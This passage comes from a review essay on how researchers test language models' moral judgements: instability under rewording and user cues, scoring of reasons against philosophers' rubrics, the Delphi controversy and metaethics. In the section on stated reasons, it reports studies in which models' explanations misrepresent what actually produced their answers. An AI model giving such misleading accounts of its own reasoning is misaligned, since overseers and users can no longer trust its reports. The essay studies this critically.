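Neither telling the models to ignore irrelevant context nor letting Qwen reason first reliably helped. In one case, Qwen reasoned that a bad experience with a roommate might have put the user in a bad mood and so influenced their decision. That reasoning is sensible for predicting someone's behaviour but a poor way to decide what they should do.

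Three of the four models were very small, and GPT-4.1 consistently showed smaller effects. The results are good evidence that a model can give an immoral answer for an irrelevant reason, but weak evidence about how often the best current models do so.

### Pressure from the user

Users often signal which verdict they want. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva added short cues of this kind to the forum posts, and 10.8% of verdicts changed. Surface edits had changed 7.5%, so the cues' content probably accounts for only about 3 percentage points of the change.

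Some cues worked against the narrator. Saying that most people thought the narrator had overreacted made models blame the narrator alone 4.3 percentage points more often. Saying "I don't think I did anything wrong here" also increased blame, by 1.9 points. In one post, a man had questioned his anxious girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea. When he ended by defending himself instead of asking whether he was at fault, three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him.

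Each cue was a single sentence in the opening message, so this result doesn't show that models resist flattery. A user who keeps objecting after hearing the verdict applies more pressure. Some cues are also relevant to the verdict. For example, an admission that "this isn't the first time I've reacted this way" may be a reason for more blame.

A better test would vary what the user adds after the verdict. Suppose a chatbot has said that a woman should apologise for falsely telling a friend she was ill to get out of dinner. If she replies only that she still thinks it was fine, the verdict should stay the same. If she adds that she and her friend had agreed to use illness as a polite excuse, it should probably change. The test should also include users who insist they were more to blame than the chatbot said. Otherwise, a model that always resists leniency would seem to judge independently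 of what users want.

### Telling instability from proper sensitivity

A model that never changed its verdict would also judge badly. In an account of work by the philosopher Joshua May and colleagues, UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site, gives the example of lying to a spouse, which is usually wrong but may be fine if it protects a surprise party. Whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. A good test therefore compares a scenario with two altered versions, one that changes an irrelevant detail and one that changes a relevant detail.

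The table applies this to the birthday lie, using invented probabilities that each model blames the woman. In the last version, she says she is ill to hide that she is collecting the friend's present.

| Model | Dinner on Monday | Dinner on Tuesday | Lie protects a surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Properly sensitive | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| Rigid | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Unstable | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

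If the researcher changed only the reason for the lie, the unstable model would look as good as the properly sensitive one, and changing only the day would make the rigid model look best. How much the verdict moves after a relevant change means little until we know how much it moves when nothing relevant has changed.

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) used this kind of design to test nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The models acted as agents in three workplace dilemmas. Each dilemma had five paraphrases and five levels of stakes, and each model faced every combination 100 times.

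One dilemma asked whether to recommend a more expensive service to a confused elderly customer. Sonnet 4.6 recommended it in 96% of runs when the extra cost was trivial and in 2% when it was half the customer's monthly pension. We should want this kind of change. GPT-5.4 recommended the service less often as the price rose, but more often again at the highest price, which is hard to defend.

Paraphrasing alone also had large effects. At one level of stakes, Sonnet 4.6's rate of choosing an action varied by 99 percentage points between paraphrases, and eight of the nine models varied by more than 50 points in at least one of the 15 combinations of dilemma and stakes. With 100 runs per version, chance can't explain gaps that large. These figures are each model's largest gap, so they don't describe its typical behaviour.

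A model's verdict could also be too stable. In a dilemma about a financial company's data policies, Sonnet 4.6 nearly always gave the customer the details directly. It often still did so when told that the internal documents contained errors and that the customer would rather read the policy online.

Libert and colleagues suggest that agents built on language models may not yet be the kind of thing that can be aligned. Three dilemmas are too few to support such a broad conclusion, especially as some models did very well on one of them. The results do show that a model's score on one dilemma, in one wording, is a poor predictor of its score on a different dilemma or wording.

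Researchers still have to decide which details are morally relevant, and human reactions can't settle that. In *A moral Turing test*, 30 people and two GPT-3.5 models judged dilemmas in which sacrificing someone meant either a personal act, such as pushing them onto a track, or a more impersonal one, such as pulling a lever. The models reproduced the human tendency to object more to the personal act, but that doesn't show that the personal act is morally worse. Sauter and Schirmer likewise varied details that psychologists know influence people, such as how close the person is to those affected.

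### How instability limits agreement with people

Unstable verdicts also limit how closely a model can appear to agree with people. Spearman's attenuation formula estimates the effect for correlations:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(human reliability × model reliability).

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores between scenarios that would reappear if researchers measured again. If human reliability is 0.6 and model reliability is 0.8, a true correlation of 1 between human and model scores would appear as √(0.6 × 0.8), or about 0.69. An observed correlation of 0.55 would then correspond to a true one of about 0.79.

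The formula assumes that:

- each score is a stable value plus a random error that averages zero and is unrelated to the stable value;
- people's errors are unrelated to the model's errors;
- both reliabilities come from scenarios and scores comparable to those used for the correlation.

The assumption that errors are unrelated is the most doubtful one for moral questions. If a loaded word pushes both people and the model towards blame, their scores will rise together and the observed correlation can exceed 0.69. Dividing by 0.69 would then exaggerate the true agreement. The formula also ignores constant biases, so a model that rates every act two points more leniently than people do can still correlate perfectly with them.

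Huang's results give a rough idea of how reliable real models are. When models rated actions on numerical scales, the reliability of a single form of the question ranged from 0.79 to 0.97. With human reliability at 0.6, the cap on the correlation would be between 0.69 and 0.76, and a perfectly stable model would raise it only to 0.77. Human disagreement therefore limits the correlation more than the model's instability does here. Yes-or-no verdicts were much more sensitive to wording than these ratings, so their cap could be much lower.

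Researchers can raise a model's reliability by averaging its verdicts over several forms. If one form has a reliability of 0.8 and the errors in different forms are independent, the average of six has a reliability of 0.96, which raises the cap from 0.69 to 0.76. Averaging is a good way to study a model's general tendencies, but someone who asks a chatbot for advice usually gets one answer to one wording, so the reliability of a single form matters more to them.

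## Checking the reasons a model gives for its verdict

A model with a poor reason for its verdict can get one case right and a very similar case wrong, so a test of verdicts alone can miss the problem. Suppose two chatbots tell the woman who lied about the birthday dinner that she wronged her friend. The first objects to the lie, and the second to her missing the dinner. They get the same score on a benchmark of verdicts. But if she had stayed at home and told the truth, the first should clear her, while the second would still blame her.

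### Moral performance and moral competence

Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance from moral competence in a 2026 *Nature* paper. As UAB Reporter explains, a model performs well if it produces morally appropriate answers, and is competent if it bases those answers on morally relevant considerations.

Haas and colleagues worry that a model can perform well by imitation. Models have trained on the moral test questions that researchers wrote for people, along with commentary on the answers, and they are good at guessing what a questioner wants to hear. A model could therefore repeat a familiar argument about a familiar dilemma and then fail on a case nobody has discussed. Haas and colleagues recommend new questions designed to prevent such guessing, including a strange family case involving artificial insemination. Joshua May, a co-author, believes that current systems lack moral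 competence, but the paper's main criticism is that existing tests can't establish it. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar likewise object that evaluations mostly check whether models match human judgements.

A model's reasons matter to a hospital that uses it for decisions about organ transplants, because the hospital can check only a few of those decisions in advance. Haas and colleagues argue that competence is likely to be the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale. If the hospital could check every decision in advance, there would be a good case for judging the model on performance alone.

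### When the stated reason didn't produce the answer

The reason a model gives for a verdict may not describe what produced that verdict, so asking for reasons is not a sure test of competence. The model writes its reason by predicting text, just as it writes everything else. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier evidence on this. Turpin and colleagues found that step-by-step explanations can misrepresent what caused a model's answer, and Yanda Chen and colleagues found the same in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, which reason at length before answering.

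One check is to rewrite the story without the feature that the rationale cites, such as the woman's lie. If the chatbot still assigns her as much blame, its verdict probably didn't depend on the lie, although the rationale may have omitted a second reason.

Kasat and colleagues looked for a mismatch without using such rewriting. They gave 13 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1, six classic dilemmas and had another model sort more than 600 answers by Kohlberg's stages of moral development. In this psychological scheme, people start by avoiding punishment (stage 1), later follow rules and social expectations (stages 3 and 4), and may eventually reason from abstract principles (stages 5 and 6). Typically, about half of human answers are at stage 4 and 20% are at stages 5 and 6, whereas 86% of the models' answers were at stages 5 and 6.

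For most models, the reasons they gave were associated with the actions they chose (Cramér's V was 0.61, on a scale from 0 to 1). But some models used the language of universal principles while choosing actions that Kasat and colleagues considered more typical of stages 3 and 4. This mismatch between reasons and actions was largest for GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B. They suggest that training has taught models the rhetoric of mature moral reasoning without the reasoning itself, and call this "moral ventriloquism".

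The evidence for a mismatch is weaker than it sounds, because Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, not choices. In the Heinz dilemma, one of the six, a man can't afford the drug that would save his dying wife and must decide whether to steal it. He might refuse because he fears prison, a low-stage reason, or because he thinks nobody may ever take another person's property, a high-stage one, so the refusal alone can't be assigned a stage. A chatbot that says a promise must come first and then recommends breaking it would show a clearer mismatch.

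Kasat and colleagues also found that each model stayed at nearly the same stage in all six dilemmas, and they take this as a sign that the models weren't responding to the differences between the dilemmas. But a philosopher who always reasoned from principles would stay at one stage too, even when applying a different principle to each dilemma. Another difficulty, which the researchers acknowledge, is that the highest stages closely resemble the kind of answer developers reward in training. The models that sorted the answers into stages had the same kind of training.

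### Same verdict, different principles

In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon and colleagues compare the reasons that people and models state for their verdicts. They chose stated reasons because a user can inspect and challenge a reason whatever produced it, and they avoid claims about what caused a verdict.

The study used 500 short cases from ETHICS, 100 from each of its five parts, and left out items that depended on facts or obvious wording. Three annotators from a pool of five judged each case, and so did seven models. When annotators or models called an everyday act wrong, they ticked one or more of ten principles, such as avoiding harm, telling the truth, keeping promises and showing respect. For excuses, they also chose a single status, such as "irrelevant" or "morally wrong". For claims about justice, they chose a basis, such as "deserved".

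The three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2) matched the majority verdict on 88.3% to 88.9% of items. Two annotators gave the same verdict 88.1% of the time, but we can't compare these figures directly, because a majority is usually easier to match than one person. If annotators vote independently, an extra annotator would match the majority of three on between 88.1% of items (if all the disagreement comes from evenly split items) and 92.6% (if every item is equally contested). So the frontier models did about as well as an extra annotator would at the low end of that range.

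The paper's kappas make the models look better than this because they correct for different levels of chance agreement. Frontier models have kappas of about 0.85 against the majority, which imply 22% agreement by chance, while the annotators' kappa of 0.755 implies 51%. The models' chance level is probably lower because their kappas pool all five tasks, and so include pairs of answers that could never be given to the same question, such as "morally wrong" and "option A is better". With the annotators' chance level, the frontier models' kappas would be about 0.76 to 0.77.

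Machidon and colleagues measured Jaccard overlap for the principles, which is the number both parties ticked divided by the number at least one ticked. If one person ticks harm and respect and another ticks harm and truthfulness, the overlap is one third. For status and basis, where each party gave one answer, they used plain agreement.

| Reason | Two people | Person and model | Two frontier models |
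|---|---|---|---|
| Principles for everyday acts (overlap) | 0.420 | 0.350 | 0.687 |
| Principles for excuses (overlap) | 0.265 | 0.235 | 0.478 |
| Status of an excuse (agreement) | 0.632 | 0.537 | 0.767 |
| Basis of a justice claim (agreement) | 0.727 | 0.648 | 0.760 |

The moral reasons given by a person and a model overlap by 0.350, but those given by two people overlap by only 0.420, so the lower figure is not strong evidence that models have different moral reasons from people. A person and a model fall 0.650 short of complete overlap, and two people fall 0.580 short. Only the difference of 0.070, about 11% of the shortfall between a person and a model, is more than people's own disagreement would produce. The same calculation gives 4% for the principles behind excuses, 21% for the status of an excuse and 22% for justice.

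This calculation understates how far the models fall short because, as with verdicts, an oracle would predict people's answers better than a second person does. If a share *m* of people choose the most popular status for an excuse, two people agree at least *m*² of the time, so the oracle's average score is at most √0.632, or about 0.795. The models therefore fall between 0.10 and 0.26 short of the best possible agreement on status, while a second person falls at most 0.16 short.

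The smallest gap, a difference of 0.030 in the principles for excuses, could easily be chance. Each row of the table rests on at most 100 cases, and the human figure for status alone has a standard error of roughly 0.04.

Machidon and colleagues argue that the divergence isn't simply noise, because annotators mostly agreed on verdicts and frontier models agreed with one another even more (91.2%). But people can agree on verdicts and still choose their reasons haphazardly. The direction of the differences is much better evidence, since careless choices would not make several models differ from annotators in the same direction. When assigning a status to an excuse, annotators most often chose "irrelevant" (37.9% of choices), while frontier models chose "morally wrong" 57.0% of the time. When judging everyday acts, frontier models cited respect more often than people did (25.7% of mentions against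 18.4%) and cited truthfulness and promise-keeping less often.

So the models differ systematically from these annotators, but by less than the raw overlap suggests. It is less clear whether they differ from people in general, because the five annotators share a broadly Central European background and another five might use "irrelevant" less often. Comparing each annotator's choices with those of the other four would show whether the models differ from people more than people differ from each other.

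Some mismatches also depend on how the form divides reasons into categories. In one item, someone who should pay cash at a toll booth says, "No because I stole this car." Everyone rejected the excuse. Two of the three annotators called it irrelevant, and every model called it morally wrong. The excuse is both, but the form allowed only one answer. In another item, someone says they needn't walk the dog soon because they walked him yesterday. Several models called this excuse morally wrong, which is hard to defend, because the problem is that yesterday's walk doesn't remove the need for one today.

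A verdict score does not show how closely a model's reasons match those of human annotators. Claude and Gemini matched the majority verdict almost equally often (88.9% and 88.7%), but Gemini's mix of reasons was substantially further from the annotators' mix than Claude's was.

### Scoring reasons against philosophers' criteria

Ticking boxes shows which principles a model names but not whether it reasons well with them. For *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy, about two thirds of them with doctorates, to write down what good reasoning about a dilemma should include. The dilemmas range from whether to eat a bad meal that a friend has cooked to whether an AI research agent should bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Each of the 1,000 dilemmas has a rubric of at least 20 marking criteria, which a second expert reviewed.

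Each criterion has a weight from −3 to +3, with negative weights for faults. A model earns the weight, ignoring the sign, by doing something good or avoiding a fault, and its score is the share of the total weight it earns. Suppose the rubric for the birthday lie has four criteria: separating the lie from the absence (+3), considering the friend's feelings (+2), suggesting how to apologise (+1), and advising the woman to keep up the lie (−2). A reply that does the first two, doesn't suggest how to apologise and avoids the fault scores 7 out of 8 (3 + 2 + 2).

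Chiu and colleagues scored the reasoning that 14 models wrote before their final answers. In the main results, this reasoning met an average of 81.1% of the criteria for avoiding harmful advice, but only 47.9% of those for logical reasoning, such as explaining how one consideration bears on another. (The paper's discussion gives lower averages, 77.5% and 41.5%, which don't match these results.) The criteria for avoiding harm are easier to meet, partly because even an empty response would meet them.

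A score of this kind also depends on how much a model writes. In several families of models, a smaller model scored higher than the largest, and Chiu and colleagues suggest that smaller models spell out steps that larger ones leave implicit. For closed models, the researchers usually had only a summary of the reasoning. A model's score for its reasoning also did not predict the score for its final answer very well. The correlation across models was 0.21, or 0.47 after dividing both scores by length, and neither was statistically significant. Dividing by length could itself create a correlation if some models write at length in both their reasoning and their final answers.

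In a separate set of 150 dilemmas, the experts asked models to reason within a named theory, which removes the need to agree on which considerations matter most. Models satisfied about 65% of the criteria for utilitarianism and Kantian ethics, but 58% for virtue ethics and 57% for contractarianism, which bases morality on agreements that self-interested people would make. These differences suggest that some of the apparent moral reasoning is familiarity with the best-known theories, although the other theories' rubrics may be harder to satisfy.

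### Do the models fall short, or does the test?

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that the low scores come mostly from the test. A good answer follows one line of argument and leaves a lot out, so an omission doesn't show that the model overlooked the point. They therefore had the tested models write a rubric for each dilemma, as the philosophers had done. GPT-OSS-120B, the model that marks answers in MoReBench, then judged for each human criterion whether the tested model's rubric made the same point.

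| Model | Human criteria covered by its list | Score of its open answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

Zhu and Lazar conclude that models, even small ones, can identify most of what the philosophers considered relevant. They also grant that listing considerations is a different skill from organising them into a good answer. Someone who wants advice about a friend needs a model with the second skill, so the open answers still matter.

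The small models' results also give reason to doubt the measure. The three frontier models' lists covered only 2.8 percentage points more on average than those of the four small models, although their open answers scored 15 points higher. Llama 3.1 8B's list covered more than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Either small models identify what matters morally nearly as well as the best models do, or the judge gives a "yes" too readily to tell them apart.

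The judge may well overstate how many human criteria a list covers, because each list has at least 20 items and a match with any of them is enough. If the judge wrongly matched a human criterion to an unrelated item 5% of the time, and these mistakes were independent, it would find a match in a list of 20 unrelated items about 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). Lists that truly covered 50% and 80% of the human criteria would then appear to cover about 82% and 93%. General items such as "considers the effects on everyone involved" are especially likely to produce false matches.

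Nobody seems to have checked how well the judge matches a criterion against a whole list. Chiu and colleagues had tested it on a different task, deciding whether an answer met a criterion. Its F1 against one expert's marks was at least 0.76 for every group of answers, and agreement between two experts had a kappa of 0.75. Those figures are decent, but a whole list gives the judge many more chances to accept a wrong match.

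Zhu and Lazar's own comparison of wording gives a much lower figure. Across 500 dilemmas, only 53.5% of the distinct points in the human rubrics had a close match in a model's list, according to a numerical measure of text similarity. That figure is probably too low. In another part of their study, GPT-5.4 rated 5,181 pairs of human and model criteria as matching or nearly matching, and a third of those pairs fell below the same similarity threshold. But GPT-5.4's ratings were lenient. For example, it paired a requirement to show how the conclusion follows from the premises with one to explain how competing considerations weigh against each other, though an answer could easily do one without the other. The true coverage is probably between the two figures.

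One change in the scoring works against Zhu and Lazar's conclusion. An open answer gets credit for avoiding a fault even if it doesn't mention the fault, but a list gets credit only if it names the fault. Fewer than one in ten criteria describe faults, so the effect is probably small.

To help settle this, researchers could run a control in which the judge estimates how much of a human rubric is covered by a list written for a different dilemma. If coverage is near zero, the small models' results are impressive. If it is 60%, most of their apparent coverage comes from remarks that would suit any dilemma.

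The most important missing measurement is what share of the criteria in one philosopher's rubric another philosopher would cover. The second expert on each MoReBench rubric edited the first expert's list, so we don't know how much a list written independently would have differed. If two philosophers working separately covered only 70% of each other's criteria, a 70% score on a model's open-ended answer wouldn't be evidence of poor reasoning.

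For a human comparison, Chiu and colleagues had experts write high-quality reasoning of about 500 words for 30 dilemmas, with two groups arguing for opposite conclusions. The groups scored 0.53 and 0.55. It is unclear from the published formula whether 0.53 means 53% of the available weight or, on a scale from −1 to 1, about 77%. Frontier models' open answers scored 68% to 72%, which is well above the experts on the first reading and slightly below them on the second. Neither reading suggests that models reason much worse than philosophers. The similar scores for opposite conclusions are some evidence that the rubrics don't favour one side, though with 30 dilemmas a difference of several points could go undetected.

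### Extra considerations and easier criteria

Zhu and Lazar also argue that the models' lists included considerations the philosophers had missed. In 100 dilemmas, they counted 5,748 criteria that appeared only in the models' lists and 2,542 that appeared only in the philosophers'. One dilemma concerns a journalist deciding whether to write a tribute to a band after credible allegations against its singer. Only the philosophers' list contained the point that the other band members may be blameless, while only GPT-5.4's included the possibility that the journalist's lifelong love of the band could bias them.

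The ratio exaggerates the models' advantage in spotting moral considerations. Their lists were about 18% longer than the philosophers', and 2,559 of their extra criteria concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as presenting the dilemma in a balanced way or offering concrete steps. Another 829 concerned uncertainty and the limits of one's perspective. Without these two groups, the ratio falls to about 1.4. On consequences, harm and benefit, the models and philosophers had nearly equal numbers of extra criteria (878 and 917). Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that some of the models' extra criteria may not count as moral considerations.

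They also argue that many human criteria were too narrow. MoReBench's experts were told to write criteria that most good answers would meet. GPT-5.4 checked 11,450 human criteria, judged that 44% failed this requirement, and rewrote those. Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. The average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9% to 89.3%.

Some of the original criteria were unfair. One required an answer to point out that habitually ignoring a therapist's advice sets a bad precedent, which a thoughtful answer about whether to take medication could easily leave out. But the rewritten version requires only that the answer address the importance of the therapist's recommendation and the user's reasons for hesitating, which almost any answer would do. On the rewritten criteria, average scores rose from 58.5% to 96.3% for three of the strongest models and from 54.1% to 94.4% for two small ones,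 which is too high to show which models reason well.

Zhu and Lazar make a good case that a score of 70% on MoReBench isn't a sign of poor moral reasoning, but they have much less evidence that models reason well. Their replacement measures hardly distinguish a small model from a frontier one, and they acknowledge that the rubrics can't test whether an answer's recommendation follows from its argument.

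### Finding what matters among irrelevant details

Even a perfect rubric would leave out part of the task, because whoever writes a dilemma has already decided which facts to include. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, point out that test cases usually omit irrelevant details, use loaded verbs such as "steal" and "lie", and end by asking for a choice. The woman with the birthday lie might instead send a chatbot six paragraphs about her week, the restaurant and the bus timetable, and mention in passing that she had texted her friend about having a temperature, without calling the text a lie.

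Kilov and colleagues tested this in two experiments. They asked members of the public and six models to identify the relevant features of a case, weigh them, say why they matter, reach a judgement and name any further information needed. In each experiment, nearly 600 other people then compared pairs of responses without knowing which came from a model.

The first experiment used 12 published cases. No model did significantly worse than the human responses on any of the five tasks, and GPT-4o did significantly better on four. Its advantage in identifying relevant features corresponds to beating a human response about 58% of the time.

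For the second experiment, the researchers wrote 12 new cases that included irrelevant details and avoided loaded language. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 now did significantly worse than people at identifying which features mattered. Claude's result corresponds to winning about 41% of comparisons. The other three models did about as well as people. No model did significantly worse than people at giving reasons for the features or at reaching a clear conclusion.

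The human responses were better than typical ones. For each published case, the researchers picked the best of four to six answers from members of the public, partly for how persuasive its reasons were, but they used each model's first response. This made the comparison harder for the models, but it can't explain why the models did worse in the second experiment, because the researchers selected human responses the same way both times.

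The drop could have causes other than irrelevant detail. The models couldn't have seen the new cases in training, and the assessors were mostly from the United Kingdom instead of North America. A cleaner test would present the same new cases, with and without the irrelevant detail, to the same group of assessors. The models are also several generations old. Still, the result fits with the evidence that irrelevant context can shift a model's verdict, and it is a good reason not to use tidy dilemmas to predict how a chatbot will handle a long, messy message.

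Kilov and colleagues also had professional philosophers respond to the new cases. The assessors did not rate the philosophers' responses significantly higher than the public's on any of the five tasks. Members of the public may be poor judges of philosophical skill, or the selected lay responses may have been unusually good. If neither is true, there is less reason to treat a rubric written by philosophers as the standard for good moral reasoning, as MoReBench does.

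## Deciding whether a moral judgement can be called right or wrong

When a model and most annotators both call an act wrong, researchers often report that the model was correct. That is fair if "correct" means that the model predicted the annotators' answer. To conclude that the act is wrong, they must also assume that the annotators are right, or at least likely to be. Much research depends on assumptions of this kind. Snoswell and colleagues found that 52 of 69 papers on models' moral competence compared verdicts with a reference standard, such as crowdworkers' labels or expert judgements.

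### Delphi and its critics

The best-known dispute about this premise concerns Delphi, a model that the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained it on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements, most of them from Social Chemistry 101 (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021). Users typed a short description of an act and received a brief verdict. Delphi classed killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong.

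The researchers reported that Delphi gave the correct judgement on 92.8% of new examples, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3. The 92.8% appears to be the average of two results (91.2% and 94.3%) from a test in which three crowdworkers decided whether each of Delphi's answers was plausible, whereas GPT-3's 60.2% matches the average of its automatic scores, which compared its answers with the recorded labels. Delphi still outperformed GPT-3 on the automatic measure, averaging about 96%. But for descriptions of acts, this measure counts "good" and "up to the individual" as the same answer. When they were counted separately, Delphi matched 80.4% of the labels.

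All these figures measure agreement with crowdworkers. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, argue that no such figure can show that a verdict is morally right. They compare Delphi's method to a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess came very close. An ox has a weight that anyone can check, and they consider it a category error to treat morality the same way. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), an early response to Delphi, had made the same objection. Talat and colleagues add that most people in some parts of Europe hold prejudiced views about Roma. A model trained on labels from those people could predict those labels perfectly and would be just as prejudiced.

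The example of prejudice is a better argument than the example of the ox. Averaging guesses of the ox's weight works because high and low guesses cancel out. If everyone had made the same mistake about its size, the average would be wrong too, even though the ox has a definite weight. So when people share a prejudice, their agreement doesn't show that they are right, whether or not moral questions have objective answers.

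Talat and colleagues also reject the claim that Delphi is purely descriptive. Its answers took the form "It's wrong". The researchers argue that a system that issues such judgements can't avoid reinforcing norms. Changing the answer to "most of our annotators would call this wrong" would remove much of the problem, though some users would still take it as advice. Some of Delphi's judgements weren't about morality. For example, it called drinking soy milk bad for someone with a soy allergy, which is a matter of health.

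Talat and colleagues' final objection is that societies revise their moral views through argument, as they did about slavery, and nobody can argue with an average or hold it responsible. This is a good reason not to let a predictor settle moral questions, but a much weaker reason not to use one to study what people currently think. They accept that such a model might be useful for studying opinion if researchers compared it with surveys and other established methods.

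### The Delphi researchers' reply

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues describe their aim more carefully in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025). They say that Delphi predicts the moral judgements of US participants, that they didn't design it to prescribe a "moral truth", and that it isn't ready to be an authority on anyone's decisions. They release the training data without necessarily endorsing the judgements in it. They no longer infer correctness from agreement, which was the most important point in dispute.

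Jiang and colleagues still defend ordinary people's judgements as a starting point, appealing to the philosopher John Rawls. In 1951, Rawls proposed looking for the principles behind people's judgements of many particular cases. He later argued that principles and judgements should each be adjusted to fit the other, a method called reflective equilibrium. If a principle conflicts with a firm judgement, we may revise the principle, but we may also reject a popular judgement that conflicts with a well-supported principle. Under this method, people's labels are evidence that can be overruled. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Delphi only learns from judgements and does not use principles to correct them.

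Rawls was also more selective about which judgements to use. His 1951 paper, *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, requires judges who are reasonable, informed and sympathetic, who have looked into the facts, and who have nothing to gain from the outcome. Crowdworkers who label one-line descriptions for pay may not meet those conditions.

To test Delphi for bias, Jiang and colleagues used the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as their standard instead of the labels. They combined 38 rights from it with 213 social groups, producing 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property", and counted every disagreement as an error. Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the statements overall and with about 6% of those concerning groups defined by wealth or class. When the statements said that people *should* have these rights, the overall figure fell to 0.2%. Some of the original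 errors may therefore have occurred because Delphi treated the statements as claims about how the world is.

The researchers assumed that every group should have these rights, rather than asking annotators. This assumption is good but normative, so an "error" on this test means something different from a mismatch with a crowdworker's label.

A hybrid system combined Delphi with ten moral rules, such as not killing. Accuracy rose by 3.7% on difficult, morally charged questions from Delphi's public website but fell by 2.0% on the original labels. The fall could have come from applying the rules crudely. But if the rules improved the verdicts, then a model can agree less with its annotators as its moral judgement improves.

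### Do crowdworkers' labels represent moral theories?

Most sections of the ETHICS dataset are based on moral theories or principles. Clausen and colleagues object that its creators claimed to apply normative principles independently of people's actual judgements, but left that work to anonymous crowdworkers. They therefore consider the dataset descriptive. If they are right, a high score on the section about duty shows that a model agrees with crowdworkers about duties, not that it can apply a theory of duty.

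This objection is less damaging for the utilitarian section. Many utilitarians need to know how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is, and ordinary people are a good source for that, though they have no similar authority on what Kant's principles imply.

Using crowdworkers also has some merit when the cases are easy. Jiang and colleagues explain that ETHICS excludes divisive topics, such as mercy killing and capital punishment, by design. If nearly everyone and every major theory agree about an act, it matters little who labels it. But good results on such cases are weak evidence about cases where the theories conflict.

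Clausen and colleagues recommend saying that a model "agrees" with people instead of calling it "accurate". Many datasets would also need an explanation of what their labels represent. By the survey's count, nine of the 45 datasets didn't properly define the theory they relied on, and eight more specified no theory.

### What "right" could mean

The question of what would make the annotators right belongs to metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral judgements mean and what, if anything, makes them true.

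Moral realists think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If slavery is wrong, it was wrong even when most people approved of it. On this view, when two people disagree about whether an act is wrong, at least one of them is normally mistaken. Realists don't have to claim to know which one, or that every moral question has a definite answer.

Moral relativists think that moral claims are true or false only relative to a standard, usually that of a culture. Realists can accept that cultures have different moral codes, but relativists also think that people from two cultures can make opposite moral judgements and both be right, much as people in Britain and France can both be right about which side of the road to drive on. Members of a culture can still be mistaken about what their shared standard requires.

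Relativists need to specify that standard. If it is majority opinion, every reformer is wrong until most people agree. If it is a culture's deeper principles, the majority can misapply them. For example, some Americans professed that all men were created equal while keeping slaves.

Expressivists think that a moral judgement primarily expresses an attitude, such as disapproval, and doesn't describe a fact. A. J. Ayer, who defended an early version in 1936, concluded that moral judgements are neither true nor false. Later expressivists, such as Simon Blackburn, argue that we can still call them true. On this view, saying "it's true that cruelty is wrong" expresses much the same disapproval as saying "cruelty is wrong". Expressivists see moral disagreement as a clash of attitudes, which can continue even if both sides agree on all the facts.

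According to expressivism, moral judgements express attitudes such as disapproval. If a language model has no attitudes, it may not be making a moral judgement when it writes "that was wrong". People can still accept or reject the sentence, so researchers can evaluate it without settling whether the model disapproves of anything.

Philosophers are divided about these views. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, about 62% accepted or leaned towards moral realism and about 26% towards anti-realism.

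### Mackie's argument from disagreement

The philosopher J. L. Mackie thought that disagreement counts against realism. In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), he argued roughly as follows:

1. Moral codes differ between societies, between periods, and between groups within one society.
2. One explanation is that there are objective values, which most people perceive badly. Another is that people's codes reflect the way they live.
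3. The second explanation is better. For example, people seem to approve of monogamy because they live in monogamous societies, and not the other way round.
4. So there are probably no objective values for people to perceive.

Mackie accepted that people intend their moral judgements as claims about objective values. He thought there were no such values, so he concluded that these claims are false, a view called error theory.

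Realists reply that some moral disagreements come from factual errors. Two parents who disagree about smacking may both care about their child's welfare but have different beliefs about whether smacking does lasting harm. If good evidence would bring them to agree, their dispute is no reason to doubt that there is a moral answer. Other disagreements come from bias. Slave owners had a financial interest in believing that slavery was acceptable, so their approval is poor evidence that it was.

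People can also apply the same principle in different circumstances. A nomadic group that leaves its dying members behind may care about them as much as a society with hospitals does, but be unable to carry them without others starving. Mackie thought this reply was too limited because, in his view, people often react directly to an act rather than derive their verdict from a general principle.

Finally, disagreement alone doesn't show that a question has no answer. Historians disagree about why empires fell, and physicists have disagreed about the age of the universe. Mackie granted this, but he thought scientific disagreements come from inferences based on inadequate evidence, and he found it implausible that moral disagreements do too. The argument from disagreement therefore depends on how much moral disagreement would remain among informed and impartial people. Nobody has measured that,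 and realists and their critics make very different guesses.

Disagreement between annotators is much weaker evidence than Mackie needs, because slips and vague instructions can also cause it. A dataset with many divided labels therefore does little to show that there are no moral truths. Wide agreement is also weak evidence that moral truths exist, because people could share an attitude for evolutionary or social reasons even if there were no objective values.

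### A model that sides with the minority

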